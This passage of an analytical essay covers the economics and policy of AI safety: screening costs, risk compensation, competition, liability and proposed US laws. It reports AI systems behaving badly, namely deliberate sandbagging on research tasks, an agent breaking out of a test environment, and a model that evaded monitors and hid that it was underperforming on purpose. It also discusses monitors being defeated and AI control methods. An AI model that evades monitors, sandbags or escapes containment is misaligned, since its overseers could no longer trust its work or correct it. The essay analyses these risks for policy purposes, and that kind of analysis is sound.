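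Anthropic's search for more cases gives a rough idea of how much a broad screen might flag. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that had also been online. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. If a company spent a hundred times as much on 1.9% of its actions, its total costs would nearly triple. Most of these transcripts came from testing and training, so the share could be quite different in ordinary use. A moderately priced second check could also clear most false alarms before the company spent that much on them.

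A company can also make dangerous actions easier to identify by restricting who may take them. Banks and other businesses let only a few trusted employees move large sums, and everyone else has to send them a request. Similarly, an AI company might let only one heavily checked agent change the code that trains the next model. Every change to that code would then go through that agent, so the company wouldn't have to guess which of a million actions might alter it. This works only if the other agents can't get around the restriction.

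Some harm doesn't come from a single dangerous action that can be checked. Anthropic considers one such threat, "diffuse sandbagging", separately from other threats. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can, and a model could do slightly worse on thousands of research tasks. Each result might look like an ordinary mistake, but together they could ruin a safety project.

Even with perfect screening, spending 100 times as much may not make AI safe enough. Suppose a company uses AI checkers to look for harmful actions. Because the checkers were all trained in the same way, 5% of harmful actions fool every one of them, and each checker independently misses 10% of the rest. One checker then misses 14.5% of harmful actions, two miss about 6% and a hundred still miss 5%. To do better, someone would have to invent a different kind of check. Concentrating the cost makes an expensive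 method affordable, but the method must still be capable of making AI safe enough.

### Making moderate or very strong systems safer

Improving the safety achievable for the strongest systems can also tempt developers to build them, so *Notes on risk compensation* favors work that does more for the safety of moderately capable systems, other things being equal. Ideally, this work would greatly improve the safety of a moderately capable system that developers were going to deploy anyway, while a stronger system that they are holding back would remain too dangerous to deploy.

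An invented example shows when this advice works. A developer can build a moderate system, which it values at 10, or a strong system, which it values at 20. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90% with the moderate system and 40% with the strong one. The developer multiplies each value by that chance and builds the system with the higher result, which is the moderate one (9 versus 8). A second developer builds the strong system whatever the risk.

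| Result of safety research | Cautious developer: system built and chance of no catastrophe | Reckless developer: chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | Moderate, 90% | 40% |
| Moderate system improved to 95% | Moderate, 95% | 40% |
| Strong system improved to 60% | Strong, 60% | 60% |
| Strong system improved to 97% | Strong, 97% | 97% |

The cautious developer switches once the strong system is more than 45% safe, so any improvement that leaves it between 45% and 90% makes a catastrophe more likely. An improvement beyond 90% helps. With a reckless developer, every improvement to the strong system helps, and work on the moderate one is wasted.

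Trammell's advice is therefore most useful when developers are holding back. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has recently shown some restraint. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, and that in September the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. But if such pauses last only weeks, the strong systems will still arrive soon, and someone has to make them safe.

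Another reason to work on the strongest systems, according to Trammell, is that crowding out may be weaker there. Moderate systems close to release may already be getting more safety work than systems years away, so outside research on the later systems has less to displace.

A commenter on the post adds that technical safety research helps people agree on how dangerous a system is. Without such agreement, the developer that sees the least danger is likely to go ahead first. Research that shows how unsafe a strong system still is could therefore discourage a reckless developer as well as help fix the problem.

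### Limits that depend on safeguards

Developers could also agree not to build stronger systems until their safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Constantin reports that OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

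Under such a rule, a developer cannot pass until the ceiling exceeds the required safety level. Suppose the rule requires a level of 0.99 and each unit of effort in the earlier model costs $1 million. If the ceiling is 0.98, no budget is large enough. If researchers raise it to 0.995, the developer can pass by spending $5.3 million, and at 0.999 by spending $4.7 million. Halving the price of effort would halve these costs, but it would not help a developer whose ceiling is still 0.98.

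The rule would give even a developer with no interest in safety a reason to look for effectiveness gains, because each one could let it sell a stronger system. Developers would then use much of each gain to build stronger systems, up to the new limit, as airlines did when they used better altimeters to fly planes closer together. Risk would stay near the permitted level, so safety would depend on how strict the standard was and how well anyone could check that developers met it.

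OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Its own results suggest that monitoring can get harder while other measures of safety improve. The newsletter The Rundown AI reports that in September OpenAI found its Astra model better aligned than its Sol model, but found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor. In a test based on an earlier hacking incident, Astra attempted unauthorized activity against targets in 0% of cases, compared with about 48% for Sol without its production safeguards. In other tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors and hid that it was underperforming on purpose. Those tests largely involved instructions to evade oversight, so they provide little evidence of how often Astra would do so in ordinary use. But a developer can't rely on monitoring if the model is able to evade it.

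OpenAI also doubts that alignment alone would be enough at very high levels of capability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond people's control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". If so, better alignment methods would not justify raising the limit until people also had better ways to understand and control such a system.

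The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rule. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. A low limit could hold back progress for years, and each month laboratories would be more tempted to decide that their safeguards were already adequate.

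## What gets adopted without rules, and what needs them

Companies usually adopt a safety measure voluntarily when their customers benefit and can tell that they do. In the other cases, adoption has depended on a law, a regulator or a company's own policy. The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Kind of progress | Who gained | Who bore the risk | Adoption | How the gain was spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
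| Air brakes | Performance-enhancing on passenger trains, mainly a cost on freight trains | Passengers, railroads, brakemen | Passengers and brakemen | Voluntary for passenger trains, largely by law for freight | Faster passenger trains, perhaps heavier freight trains |
| Aircraft instruments | Effectiveness gains | Airlines and passengers | Crews and passengers | Airlines wanted the benefits, regulators set the altimeter standard | Flights in cloud, closer spacing, and lower risk |
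| Anti-lock brakes and stability control | Partly a cost reduction (anti-lock brakes), effectiveness gain (stability control) | Drivers and passengers | Everyone on the road | Voluntary at first, then a rule for stability control | Perhaps slightly less careful driving |
| Human feedback | Performance-enhancing for visible faults, closer to a cost reduction for refusals | Users and developers | Users and the public | Voluntary | Wider release, perhaps a faster race |
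| Misuse filters | Effectiveness gains, then a large cost reduction | Developers and the public | Mostly people who are not customers | Voluntary, under company policy | Release of stronger models |
| Protection against prompt injection | Performance-enhancing | Users and developers | Users, and others if an attack spreads | Voluntary | Wider release and fewer requests for approval |

Brakes on passenger trains, anti-lock brakes, human feedback and protection for AI agents all spread without rules requiring them. In each case the buyer faced some of the danger and could notice at least part of the improvement. Brakes on freight trains mainly protected workers, whose deaths cost the railroads little, and most freight cars had none until around the time of the 1893 Act.

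Two measures don't fit this pattern well. Stability control protects the people who buy it, and it saved far more lives than anti-lock brakes, but carmakers had put it on only 22% of new cars by the 2007 model year. Drivers often don't notice when it acts, so many may not have known how much it could help them. Carmakers might eventually have put it on every car anyway, but the rule required them to do so by a set date.

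By contrast, Anthropic adopted misuse filters voluntarily, even though they mostly protect third parties. Its policy required adequate safeguards before releasing stronger models, so the filters helped it sell those models. That incentive lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps the policy.

The cases also differ in how much one company can achieve alone. Air brakes and better altimeters did little good until others had them too. An AI company's filter works immediately, at least until people can get the same dangerous help from a competitor's unfiltered model.

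### Why competing firms buy safety

Six chosen cases can't establish a general rule, but Tsoy's model explains why businesses might pay for safety without one. In the model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Sometimes the chatbot makes a costly mistake, such as giving unqualified legal advice to a customer who wants to cancel a booking. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such mistakes by paying for more safety training. An agency's cost per sale is

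a + b / N^β

where N is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of mistakes when N is 1, and β is how quickly data reduces them. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the cost of mistakes.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. It ignores their losses when deciding how much safety to buy. A manager maximizing the agencies' joint profit would count those losses and buy less. This is why competing firms generally invest more than the level that maximizes industry profit.

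The next table gives an example calculated from Tsoy's formulas, with β set to 1 and the similarity of the firms' products set to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The amounts of data are relative to what each of two competing firms would choose.

| Number of firms | Rivals' total loss when a firm gains $100 from safety | Safety data each firm chooses | Safety data that would maximize industry profit |
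|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $25 | 100 | 87 |
| Five | $57 | 83 | 54 |

With five firms, each buys about 50% more safety than would maximize industry profit. But each also buys less than it would with only one rival, because the benefit applies to fewer sales. More competition can therefore widen the gap between what firms buy and what would maximize industry profit, while making each product less safe. Industry profit is also a low standard, because it leaves out harm to customers that doesn't cost the firms money.

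The provider has a weaker incentive than the agencies. It earns money from safety only by charging them more for access, and it has to bargain over the fee with each one. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription. It then receives half of what its safety training saves the agencies. If quadrupling its data only doubles the benefit to them, it collects a quarter of the data that would maximize industry profit. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to collect more, but separate bargaining doesn't produce that payment.

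This shortfall doesn't always make the chatbots less safe. As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, each makes up the difference, so several firms repeat work the provider could have done once. If they rely entirely on the provider, their customers can end up with less safe chatbots.

Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophes. It applies only to errors that are common enough for more data to reduce them predictably, and that cost the company money. A catastrophe may have no earlier examples to learn from. A company also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion risks causing a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. Reducing the probability by one percentage point is worth $100 billion to the world but at most $10 billion to the company.

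### Better technology or a larger budget

Firms in Tsoy's model decide how much safety to buy by comparing its costs and benefits. Redwood Research's essay on safety and usefulness considers when real AI developers would choose similarly. Reducing the cost of safety is an improvement in safety technology. A campaign that persuades a company to delay a release instead increases its safety budget, which is the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety.

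Two kinds of developer would use better technology well. One shares the concerns of safety researchers but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor it considers dangerous is a year behind. It will adopt any technique that gives it more safety for the same delay. The other cares less about the danger but will make concessions to people who care more, for example to keep valuable employees from quitting. If those employees choose the concessions, they will ask for whatever reduces risk most for a given burden on the company.

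Cost-effectiveness matters much less when the pressure comes from people who judge safety differently. Suppose a company will spend $10 million to satisfy its critics. For that price it could either monitor its own AI agents, which would lower the risk of a disaster by four percentage points, or buy a safeguard that the critics have heard of but that lowers the risk by only one point. It buys the safeguard the critics have heard of. Even if researchers then halve the price of monitoring, the company has no reason to switch unless the critics learn enough to ask for monitoring.

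A cost reduction may therefore need publicity outside the company as well as inside it. Redwood Research suggests judging a request partly by how easy it is to understand, who already supports it and whether outsiders can verify that the company has complied. It also favors techniques that work even when a company isn't sincerely trying, such as AI control, a set of methods for limiting the harm a misaligned model can do. A commenter on the essay warned that models are getting better at hacking and might defeat many of the monitors these methods use.

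### Whether optional safety research helps reckless laboratories

Some people in AI safety worry that safety research without regulation could make AI more dangerous. Cautious laboratories would adopt each new safeguard and slow down, allowing reckless ones that ignore it to get ahead. Stronger models attract more investment and help to build their successors, so a small lead would grow. The leading laboratory would then be more reckless than if nobody had done the research.

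Whether this happens depends on how much protection the safeguard gives and how much delay it causes. Suppose a cautious laboratory and a reckless one are equally likely to win a race, and only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if the cautious laboratory wins and 20% if the reckless one does, which makes 12.5% overall. A new safeguard cuts the risk from the cautious laboratory to 2% but slows that laboratory down. Overall risk falls if its chance of winning stays above about 42%, and rises if the chance drops below that.

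The evidence is mixed on whether leading companies pull further ahead. Better models help laboratories work faster, but Redwood Research points out that advances also spread through products, new employees, conversations and hacking. Amodei says in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. No company therefore seems to have pulled far ahead, and a delay of a few weeks could change which one leads.

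Caution does seem to have a commercial cost. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to act on its mission. This is the chief executive's own account, but if it is accurate, a company can accept some delays for safety and still be ahead.

Amodei also describes a way for safety practices to spread to less cautious companies. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But interest is easier to produce than adoption, and recruits can respond only to practices they have heard about. Amodei himself does not think this is enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that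 a single company's defection could endanger the public even if most of the others operated safely.

The worry makes least sense for a pure cost reduction. Cheaper safety can speed up a cautious developer, which already pays for safety, and may lead a careless one to start buying some. The table uses the earlier single-developer model to compare a cautious developer, which values avoiding disaster at $10 million, with a careless one, which values it at $1 million.

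| | Cautious developer's safety spending | Careless developer's safety spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $2.08 million | $0 | $2.08 million |
| Price of safety effort halved | $1.39 million | $0.24 million | $1.15 million |
| Safety ceiling raised from 0.8 to 0.9 | $2.20 million | $0 | $2.20 million |

The cost reduction removes almost half of the cautious developer's disadvantage. The effectiveness gain increases the disadvantage slightly, because spending more is now worthwhile for the cautious developer, while the careless one still spends nothing. A safeguard that required months of extra testing would increase the disadvantage much more.

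Safety measures that improve performance give even a reckless laboratory a commercial reason to adopt them, so they need not affect the race at all. The argument for doing less safety research is therefore strongest for safeguards that are more effective but expensive, and whose benefits customers don't notice. Even then, it is a better argument for adding rules, since a government can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented.

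### Matching the instrument to the measure

Adoption of cheaper safety methods depends mainly on good information. A developer that already wants some safety will use a cheaper method if it knows about it and can copy it, so researchers can help by publishing their code and tests along with their results. Governments may also need to pay for some of this work, because a company that shares a method receives only part of its value. In Tsoy's model, a subsidy to whichever side is doing the extra safety training increases safety without reducing profits, but someone has to fund the subsidy. Publication won't persuade a developer that places no value on safety to adopt a method, and competing laboratories may use some of the savings to speed up development.

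Buyers need to be able to compare products on performance-enhancing safety, so developers have to publish figures, such as attack rates, from comparable tests. Where a product harms people other than the buyer, liability can give the developer a similar incentive to make it safer. In Tsoy's model, larger fines raise b, the cost of mistakes, so developers invest more in safety. Larger fines also lower profits and might slow AI adoption.

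Liability works best when victims can show who caused the harm and the company responsible can afford to compensate them. Those conditions are plausible if an agent deletes another company's files, but unlikely after a catastrophe, when the developer might be bankrupt and there might be no working court.

Companies usually adopt more effective but expensive safety measures only when a mandate, or an agreement that outsiders can enforce, requires them to. Customers won't pay for protection they can't see, and a company that goes bankrupt after a catastrophe bears only a small part of the damage. The rule also has to cover every company able to build a dangerous system, because otherwise it slows only those that comply.

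In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level below what firms already choose has no effect. A higher minimum makes their products safer and can also lead the provider of the AI model they use to invest more. If the minimum is too high, firms may stop using the AI model or its provider may leave the market. That could be a loss if the product is a travel chatbot, but if a system might cause a catastrophe, keeping it off the market may be the purpose of the rule. Tsoy's results assume perfect enforcement.

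The policy a safety measure needs can change over time. When Anthropic's filters added about a quarter to its computing costs, a law requiring every company to use something similar would have been expensive to follow. The later filters are much cheaper to run, so companies would now have less reason to object to the cost of the same requirement. The requirement would still be necessary for a company with no interest in preventing misuse.

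### American measures in late 2026

The United States has one voluntary agreement in force and several proposals for binding law. The table lists what each would do. None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026, and Amodei's proposals are an outline for legislation.

| Measure | Main requirements | Power to make a company comply | Limit on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
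| White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and board review | None, since it is voluntary | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation by independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Government can refuse approval | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and liability | Government can block release | Yes |
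| Amodei's proposals | Risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators | Government can block release, training and internal use | Yes |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to a safety accord that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

 

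*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

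The accord is best suited to spreading inexpensive practices among companies that already want them. Its signatories will meet regularly to set standards, which gives them a chance to learn cheaper methods from one another. It helps buyers less because, as Gan notes, companies don't have to publish their audit results. It also can't make an unwilling company pay for an expensive safeguard, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Another problem is that the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards are due.

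The bills in Congress come closer to the kind of rules that expensive safeguards need. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and that none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act relies most on evaluation and could help everyone better understand a model's dangers. The MONITOR Act would require a company to have a license to release an advanced model, so even a careless company would have a reason to pay for whatever safeguards the license required.

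The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Such liability would suit harm caused by badly controlled agents. The Act would also let the government set safety standards, limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticize its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

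Amodei's proposals would apply before a model reaches the public. This matters because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company that built it, where a rule on public release would not apply. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and report serious incidents. Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much stronger model can help to improve its successors. Lotz reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, and that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

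Binding rules of this kind would address Amodei's objection to relying on voluntary restraint. They would also cost Anthropic less than they would cost a competitor that has not taken the same steps, so the company has both a commercial and a safety interest in them.

### Rules that leave the method open

A law that names a particular safeguard can keep companies using it after someone has found a better one. Suppose Congress had required the first version of Anthropic's misuse filters in early 2025. When a cheaper and stronger version appeared about a year later, companies would have had to keep running the old one until Congress changed the law.

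Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that Congress can take several years to act, and AI may change completely in that time. *When Power Writes the Rules*, a commentary on his views, quotes his complaint that very minor requirements can take up "95% of our compliance efforts". Redwood Research adds that lawmakers have to choose safeguards in advance, favor those that outsiders can verify, and deal with company lobbying.

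One reply is to limit the risk and let developers decide how to stay within the limit, as regulators did for the vertical gap between aircraft. A company that found a cheaper method could then use it immediately and keep the savings. The 1893 Act also left some choice, since it required that engineers be able to control trains without hand brakes but did not specify a brake manufacturer.

Redwood Research agrees that a cap on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would lead companies to choose efficient safeguards. But it doubts that the cap would work in practice, because it expects companies to impose a risk of perhaps 10% or 20% a year. A government that believed this figure would probably do something much more drastic than set a cap. If a company instead reported that it was well below the limit, Redwood Research would distrust the assessment. If the true risk is much lower than Redwood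 Research expects, a cap might be realistic, provided that someone can measure the risk.

Nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to check whether it is below a set limit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework and found that its evaluations of severe risks and its outside audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Aviation regulators could check a limit on collisions because they had thousands of measurements of altimeter errors, but AI regulators have no comparable way to turn test results into a yearly chance of catastrophe.

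For narrower dangers, a limit may already be practical. A regulator could require a misuse filter to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack and leave its design to the company. For hidden misalignment, rules will probably have to begin with things outsiders can check, such as whether evaluators have full access and whether the company waited before putting a new model to work. These are fixed mandates too, and some may turn out to be poor choices. A 14-day wait, for example, does little good unless someone uses the time to test the model. Such mistakes would be easier to correct if the law let a regulator revise the requirements, as the SAFE AI Act would by letting the government set the safety standards.
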